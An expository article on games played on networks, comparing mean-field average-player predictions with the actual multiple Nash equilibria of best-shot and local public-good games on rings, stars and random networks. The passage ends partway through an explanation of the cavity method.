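# Multiple equilibria in games on networks and what a mean-field average can predict

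## Games on networks, their equilibria and the average-player shortcut

In a game on a network, each player's payoff depends on its own choice and the choices of the players it is directly linked to. The players may be farmers who learn from the next farm, students who follow their friends, or firms that share research. Each player is a node, and a link joins two players whose choices affect each other's payoffs. The players linked to a player are its neighbours, and the number of neighbours is its degree. Other players affect its payoff only indirectly, through their influence on its neighbours' choices.

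In the simplest of these games, each player chooses between action 1 (contribute, cooperate, adopt) and action 0 (do not). An action profile lists every player's action, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only its own action. The density, written ρ, is the share of players who take action 1, and many profiles can have the same density. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) observe in *Network Games* that even the simplest games on networks have multiple equilibria, with "a bewildering range of possible outcomes". One common response is a mean-field approximation, which replaces a player's actual neighbours with an average member of the population and solves for the density.

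Two classes of game account for most of the literature. In a game of strategic substitutes, a player gains less from taking action 1 as more of its neighbours take it. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the example of a book that friends can easily lend, where buying a copy is a waste if a neighbour already owns one. In a game of strategic complements, the gain grows as more neighbours take the action, as when learning a language becomes more worthwhile because more of the people one talks to speak it.

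A population that mixes the two motives may have no equilibrium in definite actions. In a linked pair of a conformist, who wants to match, and a rebel, who wants to differ, one player always wants to switch. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) identifies local arrangements of such players that prevent an equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) prove in *Games Played on Networks* that when all players share one motive and links run both ways, two-action games always have at least one equilibrium, and many have a large number.

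### Six players in a ring

Six players, numbered 1 to 6, play the book-lending game in a ring, so each has two neighbours. Contributing (buying the book) costs c, a number between 0 and 1. A player who contributes earns 1 − c. A player who does not contribute earns 1 if at least one neighbour does, and 0 otherwise. Each player therefore wants to contribute only if neither neighbour does. Economists call this the best-shot game.

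Two contributors cannot sit side by side in equilibrium, because either could stop and save c. Nor can three non-contributors sit in a row, because the middle one earns 0 and could earn 1 − c by contributing. Going round the ring, then, the next contributor is always two or three places on, and the steps must add up to six. That leaves 2 + 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. The first pattern gives two equilibria, with players 1, 3 and 5 contributing or players 2, 4 and 6. The second gives three: players 1 and 4, players 2 and 5, or players 3 and 6. Bisdorff and Marichal (2008), in *Counting Non-Isomorphic Maximal Independent Sets of the n-Cycle Graph*, reach the same five by a general formula for rings. (A maximal independent set is a set of nodes with no links among them to which no further node can be added; the contributors in a best-shot equilibrium always form one, on any network.)

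So the density is 1/2 in two equilibria and 1/3 in the other three. The difference matters to the group because every player has access to a book either way, but the total bill is 3c at density 1/2 and 2c at density 1/3. From the density, we can work out how many players pay but not which ones.

### The mean-field recipe

The average-player calculation takes four steps.

1. Suppose that each neighbour takes action 1 with probability ρ, independently of the others.
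2. Work out the probability that action 1 is then a player's best response.
3. Set that probability equal to ρ, since the share of players who act should match the share for whom acting is best.
4. Solve for ρ.

In the ring, acting is best when neither neighbour acts, which has probability (1 − ρ)² under step 1. This gives ρ = (1 − ρ)², whose only solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, derives the general form, with the average degree in place of the exponent 2, and applies it to this game on random networks. He also notes that many action profiles can be compatible with the resulting density.

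For six players, a density of 0.382 would mean 2.29 contributors. No equilibrium has that density, though it lies between the two equilibrium densities, 1/3 and 1/2. The error comes entirely from the independence assumed in step 1. In any equilibrium, the players without a contributing neighbour are exactly the contributors, so their share is ρ. Assuming independence replaces that share with (1 − ρ)², which is too low at density 1/2, where it gives 1/4, and too high at density 1/3, where it gives 4/9.

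The recipe can work much better with complements. If the payoffs change so that each player in the ring wants to act only if both neighbours do, the equation becomes ρ = ρ², with solutions 0 and 1. The game also has two equilibria, one where nobody acts and one where everybody does, because an active player needs both neighbours to be active, and so on around the ring. In this case the density determines what every player does.

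### What the average leaves out

The recipe uses how many neighbours each player has, but not who they are. If the ring is split into two separate triangles, every player still has two neighbours, so the answer is still 0.382. But each triangle now has exactly one contributor in equilibrium, so there are nine equilibria, all with density 1/3.

The average-player calculation also ignores the correlation between neighbours. In equilibrium, a contributor in the ring never has a contributing neighbour, but the calculation gives each neighbour a 38 per cent chance of contributing.

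*Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (Ward, Timár and Simon, 2025) specifies what such approximations average over. It starts from the exact random process on all profiles, groups profiles with the same number of active players, and replaces the individual rates of change with the group's average. The same method can be applied to the ring, with players who switch whenever they would benefit. There are 20 profiles with three contributors out of six, and two of them are equilibria, where nobody moves. Averaged over all 20, however, 2.1 contributors want to stop and 0.3 non-contributors want to start, so the averaged process drifts towards fewer contributors. Three of the 15 profiles with two contributors are equilibria, but on average 0.8 contributors want to stop and 1.2 non-contributors want to start, so the process drifts towards more contributors. The averaged process therefore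 hovers between two and three contributors indefinitely, whereas players who switched one at a time would settle in one of the five equilibria.

A finer grouping recovers part of the loss. Timár, Ward and Simon (2026), in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, also count the links between players in each pair of states. In the ring, three contributors with no link between them must form one of the two alternating equilibria. With two contributors, the extra count does not show whether they form an equilibrium, because only three of the nine unlinked pairs do. If players 1 and 3 contribute, for instance, player 5 has no contributing neighbour and wants to start.

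How much this matters depends on the network. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues, 2010) compares mean-field predictions with simulations of epidemics, voting and synchronisation on 21 real networks. The theory ignores correlation between neighbours, links among a player's neighbours and differences between communities, all of which real networks have. The predictions were still often good, mainly where neighbours have many links of their own, because a single player then has little influence on any of them. They were accurate for epidemics on a map of the internet with an average degree of only 4. A ring is among the least favourable cases because every neighbour has degree 2.

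The accuracy of a mean-field average depends on two further conditions that matter for games with many equilibria. *Dynamical Systems on Networks*, a 2014 tutorial, limits good accuracy to well-connected networks and to systems far from a bifurcation, a point where the number or the stability of the solutions changes. Accuracy on large random networks also depends on the starting point. *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations* (2025) gives a worst-case error for general starting profiles on the order of 1/√d, where d measures how many neighbours players have. That is much larger than the error when everyone starts alike. Both conditions concern predictions of population totals, which are the easiest thing for an average to predict.

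### Two meanings of "iterated"

In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game repeatedly, and "iterated" can then refer to two different situations.

In one, players adjust to the last round. Under best-response dynamics, a few players at a time switch to whatever is best against their neighbours' last actions, expecting those actions to stay the same. It matters that only a few revise at a time, because if all six players in the ring start at 0 and revise together, they all contribute, then all stop, and so on for ever. If they revise one at a time and make no mistakes, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Under imitation dynamics, players instead copy a neighbour who earned more in the last round. In the ring, a non-contributor next to a contributor earns 1, while the contributor earns 1 − c. Contributors therefore copy non-contributors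 until nobody contributes and everybody earns 0, which is not an equilibrium.

In the other situation players look ahead, so a strategy is a plan for the whole sequence of rounds and can depend on everything the player has seen so far. In the ring, such players could take turns, with 1, 3 and 5 contributing in odd rounds and 2, 4 and 6 in even ones. Everyone then contributes half the time, and no one gains by deviating because each round's profile is an equilibrium. Players who respond only to the last round would stay in the first profile, with 1, 3 and 5 contributing every time.

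History-dependent plans can also use the threat of punishment to support cooperation that a single round would not. As Jackson and Zenou explain, players who observe only their own interactions cannot directly punish a distant offender, so the response has to spread from neighbour to neighbour at a speed that depends on the links. A mean-field equation based on the last round's density omits both the threat of punishment and how it spreads.

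### The density, the type and the named player

A prediction about a game on a network can concern the density, a type of player (usually all players of a given degree, as in "players with three neighbours contribute"), or a named player.

In the ring everyone has degree 2, so a prediction by degree adds nothing to the density. In a star, one central player is linked to five others who have no other links. The same book-lending game has two equilibria on this network, one where only the centre contributes (density 1/6) and one where only the outer five do (density 5/6). Here, knowing the density is enough to tell what each individual player does. With the average degree of 5/3, the basic recipe predicts a density of about 0.41, which matches neither equilibrium.

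A degree-based mean field repeats the calculation with a separate average for the players of each degree, and it finds both of the star's equilibria. Let h be the probability that the centre contributes and m the probability that an outer player does. An outer player contributes if the centre does not, so m = 1 − h. The centre contributes if none of the five outer players does, so h = (1 − m)⁵ = h⁵, which holds only for h = 0 or h = 1. This method also suits games whose players know their own degree and little else about the network, the case that Galeotti and colleagues analyse.

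### Four questions

In equilibrium, the contributors in a ring of any size sit two or three places apart, so their density is at least 1/3 and at most 1/2.

Bisdorff and Marichal use the rule that the number of equilibria in a ring of n players is the sum of the numbers for rings of n − 2 and n − 3 players. A ring of twelve has 29 equilibria, of which two have density 1/2, three have density 1/3 and 24 have density 5/12. A ring of sixty has about 21 million. For large networks, the entropy of equilibria s(ρ) is a convenient measure of how many equilibria share a density. An N-player game has about exp(N·s(ρ)) equilibria with density ρ. In a long ring, s is zero at both ends of the range of densities and peaks at 0.281, near a density of 0.41.

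The density the players reach depends on where they start and the order in which they move. Suppose nobody contributes at first, and the six players move once each in random order, contributing if neither neighbour does. If player 1 moves first, player 1 contributes, so players 2 and 6 will not. Of the other three, if player 4 moves first, the contributors are 1 and 4, and if player 3 or 5 does, they are 1, 3 and 5. The density is therefore 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, which gives an expected density of 4/9. In a very long ring, the same procedure gives a density of about 0.432, which is higher than both the mean-field value and the density of most equilibria.

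In the ring of six, the density alone gives every player the same chance of being a contributor, 1/2 or 1/3. Observing one player can add a great deal of information. If the density is 1/2, observing player 1 reveals what the other five do. If it is 1/3 and player 1 does not contribute, two profiles remain possible. In the ring of sixty, at a density with millions of equilibria, observing player 1 helps predict the behavior of players a few places away but gives almost no information about those on the far side.

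## Graded contributions to a local public good, where the total can be fixed and the division free

In the book-lending game a player either buys a copy or does not, but many contributions come in degrees. A farmer can try a new seed on one field or ten, and a tenant can heat a flat a little or a lot, which also warms the flats next door. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) let each player choose any level of effort from zero upwards. The average effort then replaces the density.

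A player benefits from the sum of its own effort and its neighbours' effort. Call this sum the player's supply. Each further unit of supply is worth less than the one before, while each unit of own effort always costs c. There is therefore one level of supply, e\*, at which a further unit is worth exactly c. A player whose supply is below e\* gains by adding effort. A player whose supply is above e\* gains by cutting its own effort, if it has any to cut. In equilibrium, then:

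- a player who contributes has a supply of exactly e\*, counting its own effort;
- a player who contributes nothing has neighbours who provide at least e\* between them.

If we measure effort in units of e\*, a player's best response is 1 minus its neighbours' total effort, or 0 if that total exceeds 1.

### Four players who are all linked

If four players are all neighbours of one another, each has the same supply, which is the group's total effort. If the total were below 1, anyone would add effort, and if it were above 1, any contributor would cut back. The total must therefore be 1 in equilibrium, and every way of dividing it is an equilibrium, such as a quarter each, 0.7 and 0.3 from two players and nothing from the others, or everything from one player. The equilibria form a three-dimensional continuum, since three efforts can vary and the fourth makes up the rest.

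The average-player calculation gives x = 1 − 3x, so x = 1/4, which is the average effort in every one of these equilibria. The average is exact because each player's payoff depends on the others' efforts only through their total. But the calculation doesn't determine any particular player's effort, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The division matters to the players because all four get the same benefit, while each player's payoff is reduced by c times its own effort.

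### What Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved

The idea that the total can be fixed while its division varies comes from an older model of gifts to a shared good, such as a charity. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) have each person divide an income between private consumption and a gift. They prove that if both goods are strictly normal, meaning that a person with more to spend would want more of each, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with one total and one set of contributors.

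A short argument shows why. At a higher total, a contributor wants more private consumption as well, and so gives less. The sum of the gifts that people want to make therefore falls, or stays at zero, as the total rises. It can equal the total at only one point. (Two readers objected to the original proof, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992), in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, supplied a clearer one.)

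Under the theorem's assumptions, the total and the players' incomes determine every gift, so four linked players could not divide the total freely. They can in the Bramoullé–Kranton model because the cost c is constant. A player there wants the same supply whatever its income and would spend any extra income on itself, so the public good is not strictly normal and the theorem does not apply.

In the 1986 model, the division of the total changes when incomes change. Suppose that four people each have an income of 5, and that each person's payoff is private consumption multiplied by the total of gifts. A contributor does best when their private consumption equals the total, so each gives 1, the total is 4, and each consumes 4. Now transfer 0.5 from one person to another. The person who lost income gives 0.5, the person who gained it gives 1.5, and the total is still 4. *On the Private Provision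 of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) states the general result that each gift changes by exactly the amount of the transfer and private consumption does not change.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, set out the limits of this neutrality. It holds only if the transfer is among contributors and nobody loses so much that they stop contributing. If the transfer in the example is 2 instead of 0.5, the person left with an income of 3 gives nothing and the total rises to 4.25. Within these limits, an observer can't tell who gave what from the total alone, but can work out every gift if they also know the incomes.

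### Four players in a ring

If we remove two of the six links among four players so that they form a ring, the total is no longer fixed. When everyone gives 1/3, each player's supply is 1 and the total is 4/3. When players 1 and 3, who sit opposite each other, give 1 each, players 2 and 4 have a supply of 2 and give nothing, so the total is 2. Players 2 and 4 could instead be the contributors. These are the only equilibria.

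The average-player calculation, x = 1 − 2x, gives the equilibrium in which each player contributes a third, but misses the other two equilibria. Which equilibrium is better for the group depends on how fast the benefit levels off. In the even equilibrium, everyone has a supply of 1, at a total cost of 4c/3. When only two opposite players contribute, the total cost is 2c, but the other two players have a supply of 2. This is better for the group if the second unit of supply is worth more than c/3 to each of those two. Bramoullé and Kranton point out more generally that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors together have links to many others.

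An equilibrium in which everyone gives either 0 or 1 is called specialised. Its contributors form a maximal independent set, as in the book-lending game, so every equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium here. In the ring of six, graded effort also adds new equilibria. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, point out that the efforts a, b and 1 − a − b, repeated twice round the ring, are an equilibrium whenever none of the three is negative. The three equilibria with density 1/3, which were separate in the book-lending game, are now the corners of a triangle of equilibria, and at its centre everyone gives 1/3. The total is 2 everywhere in the triangle. The two alternating equilibria, with a total of 3, remain isolated.

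In both networks the total is constant within a continuum and differs only between separate equilibria or families of them. This is true on every network. The model has a potential, a single function that rises whenever a player moves to its best response:

P = (sum of efforts) − ½ (sum of squared efforts) − (sum, over linked pairs, of the product of their efforts).

In equilibrium, each contributor's effort plus its neighbours' effort equals 1. Multiplying this equation by the contributor's own effort and summing over all players shows that the last two terms of P come to half the total effort, so P also equals half the total effort. Bervoets and Faure prove that P is constant along any connected family of equilibria and that there are finitely many such families. The average effort can therefore take only finitely many values, even when there are infinitely many equilibria.

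Such continuous families of equilibria are common. A network has one whenever two of its maximal independent sets are the same size and differ in a single member, because effort can pass gradually from one of the two differing players to the other. Of the six connected networks on four players, only the ring and the star have no continuum. Bervoets and Faure checked all 11.7 million connected networks on ten players and found that at least 99.5 per cent have one.

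### The lowest eigenvalue

A neighbour's effort often replaces one's own only in part. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the amount of own effort that one unit of a neighbour's effort replaces. A player's best response is then 1 − δ × (neighbours' total effort), or 0 if that is negative. The game described so far is the case δ = 1. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) shows that whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the network's lowest eigenvalue.

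Suppose that players' efforts deviate from an equilibrium, some upwards and some downwards. For certain patterns of deviation, the total deviation of a player's neighbours is λ times the player's own deviation, with the same λ for every player. These values of λ are the eigenvalues of the network. Each player's best response then shifts by −δλ times the player's own deviation, so the shift reinforces the deviation if λ is negative. This reinforcement is strongest for the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue, λmin.

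If δ × |λmin| is below 1, even this pattern dies out, and Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. The proof uses the potential, with δ multiplying its last term. Under this condition the potential is strictly concave, so it curves downwards in every direction, including those in which several efforts change at once. At an equilibrium no player can raise the potential by changing its own effort alone, and a smooth function of this shape has only one such point. When all players have the same degree, the condition is also necessary for uniqueness.

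If four players are all linked and their deviations add up to zero, the deviations of each player's neighbours sum to minus the player's own, so λmin = −1 and the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. In the ring of four, when the deviations alternate up and down by equal amounts, both of each player's neighbours deviate the opposite way, so λmin = −2 and uniqueness fails once δ reaches 1/2.

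| δ | All four linked | Ring of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One equilibrium, total 1.82 | One equilibrium, total 2.22 |
| 0.5 | One equilibrium, total 1.60 | A continuum, total 2 |
| 0.8 | One equilibrium, total 1.18 | Three equilibria, totals 1.54, 2 and 2 |
| 1 | A continuum, total 1 | Three equilibria, totals 1.33, 2 and 2 |

On both networks the continuum appears exactly where δ × |λmin| = 1. Bramoullé and colleagues show that on any network all equilibria at this borderline have the same total contribution.

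Degree alone does not determine the lowest eigenvalue. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players, each with three neighbours. In one, the players form two sides of three and each player is linked to everyone on the other side, which gives λmin = −3. The other is a prism, two triangles joined corner to corner, with λmin = −2. The average-player calculation gives 1/(1 + 3δ) for both. At δ = 0.4 that is 0.45, which is the only equilibrium on the prism. The two-sided network has two more equilibria, in which the players on one side give 1 each and those on the other give nothing. The eigenvalue is large in magnitude on two-sided networks because a change on one side feeds back from the other at full strength. On the prism, two of the three players who respond to a change are neighbours of each other and share the adjustment.

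On networks with unequal degrees, the condition can be stricter than necessary. A star with three outer players has λmin = −1.73, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to δ = 0.58. But the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1, and from δ = 1/3 upwards the centre gives nothing and the outer players give 1 each. A prediction by degree is exactly right for this network. In their later survey, Bramoullé and Kranton give a more general rule for δ below 1: if one player's neighbours include all of another's, the first player never gives more than the second.

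These results assume that best responses are linear until they reach zero. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) drops that assumption and finds that uniqueness depends on the lowest eigenvalue, λmin, the curvature of payoffs and the strength of neighbours' influence. A special case extends the 1986 uniqueness theorem to networks. It requires each player to spend a share of any extra income on the public good that lies between 1 + 1/λmin and 1. When λmin = −1, the range is 0 to 1, which is the strict normality condition of the 1986 theorem. On the ring of four, where λmin = −2, the range narrows to between 1/2 and 1.

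### Which equilibria survive a disturbance

In the ring of four with δ = 1, suppose everyone gives 1/3, and then players 1 and 3 raise their effort by 0.01 while players 2 and 4 lower theirs by 0.01. Player 1's neighbours now give 0.02 less in total, so its best response is 0.02 above 1/3, twice the original change. The same is true of player 3, and the best response of players 2 and 4 is likewise 0.02 below 1/3. The gap widens until players 1 and 3 give 1 each and the others give nothing. If players 2 and 4 had started higher, they would have ended up as the contributors.

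The equilibria with opposite contributors withstand small disturbances. A non-contributor receives 2 from its neighbours, so it stays at zero even if one of them gives slightly less than usual, and that neighbour then returns to 1. On this network, the average-player calculation gives the only unstable equilibrium, where the average contribution is 1/3, but players who make small errors and correct them end up at an average of 1/2.

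For δ between 0 and 1, Bramoullé and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable if δ × |λmin| is below 1 on the network of contributors alone, and unstable if it is above 1. They set aside borderline cases in which a non-contributor has a supply of exactly 1. An equilibrium always meets the stability condition if its contributors have no links among themselves. If δ × |λmin| is above 1 on the whole network, every stable equilibrium has at least one player who gives nothing. They advise against looking only at symmetric equilibria, since these may be unstable.

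At δ = 1, according to the 2007 stability result as Bervoets and Faure restate it, an equilibrium is stable as a single point only if it is specialised and every non-contributor has at least two contributing neighbours. Many networks have no such equilibrium. When four players are all linked, for example, every division of the total is an equilibrium and has others arbitrarily close to it.

Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether a set of equilibria, taken as a whole, attracts play. Suppose four linked players give 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first raises its effort to 0.48. If all four then adjust gradually at the same speed, each cuts its effort by 0.02, and they settle at 0.46, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08. The total returns to 1 but the division changes, so when the set is stable, the average recovers from a disturbance while individual efforts can drift.

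Their test for whether a family of equilibria attracts play uses only the family's specialised equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each contributor forms a group with the non-contributors whose supply comes from that contributor alone. The family attracts play if, in every specialised equilibrium it contains, the members of each group are all linked to one another. A family with no specialised equilibrium never attracts play.

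In the ring of six, the triangle of equilibria with a total of 2 fails the test. When players 1 and 4 contribute, players 2 and 6 both depend on player 1 but are not linked to each other. If player 1 contributes slightly less, each of them makes up the full shortfall. Player 1 then has more than it needs and cuts back further, until play reaches the equilibrium where players 2, 4 and 6 contribute. In the two-action version a player cannot make a slight cut, so players 1 and 4 can keep contributing.

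This move raises the total from 2 to 3. Adjustment always raises the potential, which is half the total at an equilibrium, so when a small disturbance moves play from one family of equilibria to another, the new total must be higher. For the same reason, the equilibria with the highest total on a network always belong to a family that attracts play, so every network has at least one such family.

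Bervoets and Faure find a single attracting family in 68 per cent of connected ten-player networks, and in those networks only one average survives disturbances. The ring is the only four-player network with two attracting families, and both have the same total. In an eight-player network from the same paper, however, the two attracting families have totals of 4 and 3. A third family, also with a total of 3, does not attract play.

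### How fast players get there

Four linked players have a continuum of equilibrium divisions only at δ = 1. At any lower value, the only equilibrium is an equal split. The free division still matters in practice because play converges slowly when δ is near 1.

Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who move one at a time, in random order, each switching fully to their best response. They prove that an equilibrium whose non-contributors all have more supply than they need is stable under this process if δ|λmin| is below 1 on the network of contributors, and unstable otherwise. Near a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. In the long run, it is multiplied by about exp(−(1 − δ|λmin|)) or less per round, where a round is as many moves as there are players. The theorem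 applies only to play that starts close to the equilibrium, so it does not bound the time players take to get there from elsewhere.

If four linked players all start at zero and δ = 1, the first to move gives 1, the others then have no reason to give anything, and play stops. The average is certain to be 1/4, and each player has a one in four chance of being the only contributor. At δ = 0.99 the first mover again gives 1, and the next gives 0.01. Contributions then move toward an equal split of about 0.25 each, but the theorem guarantees only that the remaining distance shrinks tenfold about every 230 rounds. For a long time the total is close to its equilibrium value while the division still depends on who moved first.

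On other networks, the total can also change after play appears to have settled. Misiak and Dziubiński simulate five players in a line at δ = 0.99. If the middle player becomes inactive early by chance, the pairs on either side each move towards a roughly equal split, and the total stays near 2. The middle player has no reason to contribute while its two neighbours give slightly more than their shares. When the pairs have almost settled, the middle player's supply falls just below 1 and it starts to contribute. Its neighbours eventually stop contributing, and play ends with the middle player and the two outer players giving 1 each, for a total of 3. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. Stopping the simulation too early would give an average contribution of 0.4 instead of 0.6.

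The spectrum, the full list of a network's eigenvalues, does not predict these delays. A star of five players has the same spectrum as a ring of four plus an isolated fifth player, yet in the simulations only the ring slows down sharply near δ = 1/2.

Longer lines also have very many stable equilibria, and Misiak and Dziubiński calculate that the number grows roughly as 1.2365 to the power of the number of players. For δ between 0.618 and 1, contributors in a stable equilibrium on a line are either alone, giving 1, or in pairs, giving 1/(1 + δ) each. Exactly one non-contributor separates neighbouring groups, and two pairs never follow each other. At δ = 0.8, the average effort on a long line can lie between about 0.42, when pairs and single contributors alternate, and 0.5, when all contributors are alone. Rearranging the groups without putting two pairs next to each other changes many players'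 contributions but not the total.

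## The best-shot game: all-or-nothing contributions on random networks

When players can contribute any amount, effort can often shift gradually from one player to another without changing the total. In the best-shot game, each player contributes fully or not at all, so every equilibrium is a separate profile. A large random network still has an enormous number of these equilibria, and we can estimate how many have a given fraction of players contributing.

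### Which profiles are equilibria

The best-shot game is the book-lending game of the first section. On any network, as in the ring, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no two contributors are linked and every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour, which means the contributors form a maximal independent set.

The first condition limits the density from above and the second from below. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, cite a theorem by Moon and Moser that N players have at most 3^(N/3) equilibria. Networks of separate triangles reach this maximum, so six players in two triangles have nine equilibria.

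### The mean-field density

On a Poisson random network with average degree m, some players have no neighbours and a few have many more than m. Under the mean-field assumption, a player with k neighbours has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − ρ)^k. Cimini averages this over all players and obtains e^(−mρ).

Now suppose that a share q of the players reconsider in each round. Non-contributors without a contributing neighbour make up (1 − ρ)e^(−mρ) of the population, and they start contributing when they reconsider. Contributors with a contributing neighbour make up ρ(1 − e^(−mρ)), and they stop. The difference between the two flows is

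dρ/dt = q(e^(−mρ) − ρ).

The right-hand side is strictly decreasing in ρ, from a positive value at ρ = 0 to a negative value at ρ = 1, so it is zero at exactly one density. The population approaches this density from any starting point. The density is 0.301 for m = 4 and does not depend on the cost c or the share q.

This leaves multiplicity "reduced but not suppressed", in Cimini's words. The equation does not require the same players to keep contributing. At a density of 0.301, a contributor who reconsiders has a 70 per cent chance of finding a contributing neighbour and stopping, while others start at the same rate. This turnover is explicit in an earlier mean-field model by López-Pintado. As Cimini describes it, the model works as if the network were redrawn at random every period, so the density settles but which players free-ride can keep changing.

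A degree-based mean field improves the estimate. Let Θ be the probability that the player at the other end of a randomly chosen link contributes. A player with k neighbours contributes with probability (1 − Θ)^k. Players with many links are over-represented among neighbours and contribute less, so Θ is lower than ρ. On a Poisson network the condition becomes Θ = (1 − Θ)e^(−mΘ). For m = 4, this gives Θ = 0.261 and ρ = 0.353.

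### Players who copy

Imitation ends with no contributors on random networks, as it does in the ring. In Cimini's version, a player compares its last payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the difference. Contributors therefore copy non-contributors with probability c and never the reverse. The mean-field equation is

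dρ/dt = −qcρ(1 − ρ),

and contributions die out unless everyone contributes at the start. If half the players contribute at first, c is 1/2 and a tenth of the players reconsider each round, fewer than 1 per cent still contribute after 100 rounds.

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015), in *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, simulated this process with the same parameters on networks of 10,000 players, and the density closely followed the predicted curve. Here the average determines every player's action, because a density of 0 means that nobody contributes, but this state is not an equilibrium.

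In Cimini's calculation, players do not reach an equilibrium even if they make mistakes, copying with probability ε a neighbour who earned no more than they did. Contributions still die out if ε is below c. If ε is above c, everyone ends up contributing, which is not an equilibrium either, because any player with a neighbour could stop and save c.

### Players who settle one at a time

*Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021) proves that on a fixed network, players who best-respond one at a time stop changing their actions within two rounds from any starting profile, if everyone gets a turn in each round. After the first round no two contributors are linked, because whichever of the two moved later would have seen the other contributing and stopped. From then on no contributor has a reason to stop, and in the second round anyone who still lacks a contributing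 neighbour starts to contribute.

Dall'Asta and colleagues state that one round is enough, which is true if nobody contributes at first but can fail from other starting points. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, A and B contribute, and they move in the order C, B, A. C does nothing because B contributes, B then stops because A contributes, and A keeps contributing. C now has no contributing neighbour and needs a second turn to start contributing.

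The density that players reach from an all-zero start has a simple formula. Let ρ(t) be the share of the population that contributes once a share t of the players have moved. A large random network has very few short loops, so a player's neighbours are connected to each other almost only through the player itself. Until that player acts, they have had no common influence, and each of them has contributed with probability ρ(t), independently of the others. The next player to move therefore contributes with probability e^(−mρ), and

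dρ/dt = e^(−mρ).

The solution is ρ(t) = ln(1 + mt)/m, so the final density is ln(1 + m)/m. For m = 4 this is ln(5)/4, or 0.402. Dall'Asta and colleagues derive the same formula by removing each new contributor and its neighbours from the network and tracking how the remaining network shrinks. The formula agrees well with their simulations on networks of 1,000 players.

The mean-field density of 0.301 is a quarter lower because the mean-field equation allows contributors to stop. Neighbours' actions are independent of a player's only until the player contributes. After that, the neighbours have a reason not to contribute, and on a fixed network they respond to it, so no contributor in the real process wants to stop. The mean-field equation redraws the neighbours' actions whenever a contributor reconsiders, without accounting for its contribution, so it predicts that many contributors will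 want to stop.

The error also affects payoffs. At the mean-field density ρ, Cimini's formula gives an average payoff of 1 − cρ − ρ(1 − ρ). The last term is the share of players who neither contribute nor have a contributing neighbour, which is 21 per cent for m = 4. An equilibrium has no such players, so the average payoff is 1 − cρ. For m = 4 and c = 1/2, the mean-field payoff is 0.64, while players who settle in random order get 0.80 on average.

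Larger neighbourhoods reduce the absolute gap between the mean-field and random-order densities, but the mean-field density remains roughly a quarter too low. For m = 10, the mean-field density is 0.175 and the random-order density is 0.240. For m = 20, they are 0.110 and 0.152.

### The simulated density

Cimini and colleagues also simulated best responses on networks of 10,000 players. Half the players contributed at the start, and a tenth of all players reconsidered in each round. Whenever play reached an equilibrium, the researchers switched one random player's action and let the process continue, so a single run visited many equilibria. They repeated this on 20 networks for each setting. The simulations reached a wide variety of equilibria, all with about the same density. This density fell as the average degree rose and did not depend on the starting share of contributors.

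Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez write that the simulated density is slightly smaller than the mean-field value, but Cimini writes in his own paper that it is slightly larger.

Cimini's paper is right about the direction of the difference. Dall'Asta and colleagues also simulated best responses from various starting shares. The final density hardly depended on the starting share and agreed reasonably well with the random-order value, which for m = 4 is 0.402, well above the mean-field density of 0.301. The next calculation shows that most equilibria also have densities above 0.301, so switching one player at a time should not reverse the order.

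### How many equilibria share a density

One way to count the equilibria is to average over all Poisson networks of N players. A given set of M players is an equilibrium set if no two of them are linked and each of the other N − M players is linked to at least one of them. If p is the probability that any given pair is linked, the expected number of equilibria with M contributors is

(number of ways to choose M players) × (1 − p)^(M(M−1)/2) × [1 − (1 − p)^M]^(N−M).

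On random networks with an average degree of 4, the expected number of equilibria with a given density of contributors grows exponentially with the number of players, N, when that density is between 0.216 and 0.564. It is highest near a density of 0.37. Outside that range it shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a large network almost certainly has no equilibria there.

The average number of equilibria can be misleading near the ends of the density range, because a few networks with very many equilibria can keep it high when a typical network has none. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore estimate the number in a typical network with the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. For a Poisson network with average degree 4, this method narrows the range of equilibrium densities to between 0.244 and 0.504. The mean-field and random-order densities both lie within that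 range.

The method is easiest to follow on a regular random network where everyone has three neighbours.

1. Remove one player, j, and look at a former neighbour, i, who has two neighbours left. Because short loops are rare, the parts of the network behind those two neighbours are effectively separate branches.
2. Consider all the ways to assign actions behind i so that everyone there is playing a best response. They fall into three classes. In a share r₁ of them, i contributes. In a share r₀, i does not contribute but one of its two remaining neighbours does. In a share r₀₀, neither i nor its two neighbours contribute, which is possible in equilibrium only if j does.
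3. Work out the weight of each class for i from the shares for its two neighbours. If i contributes, neither neighbour may contribute, which has weight (1 − r₁)². If i does not contribute, neither neighbour may be relying on i, which has weight (1 − r₀₀)². That second weight includes r₀², for the case where neither neighbour contributes and i therefore relies on j.
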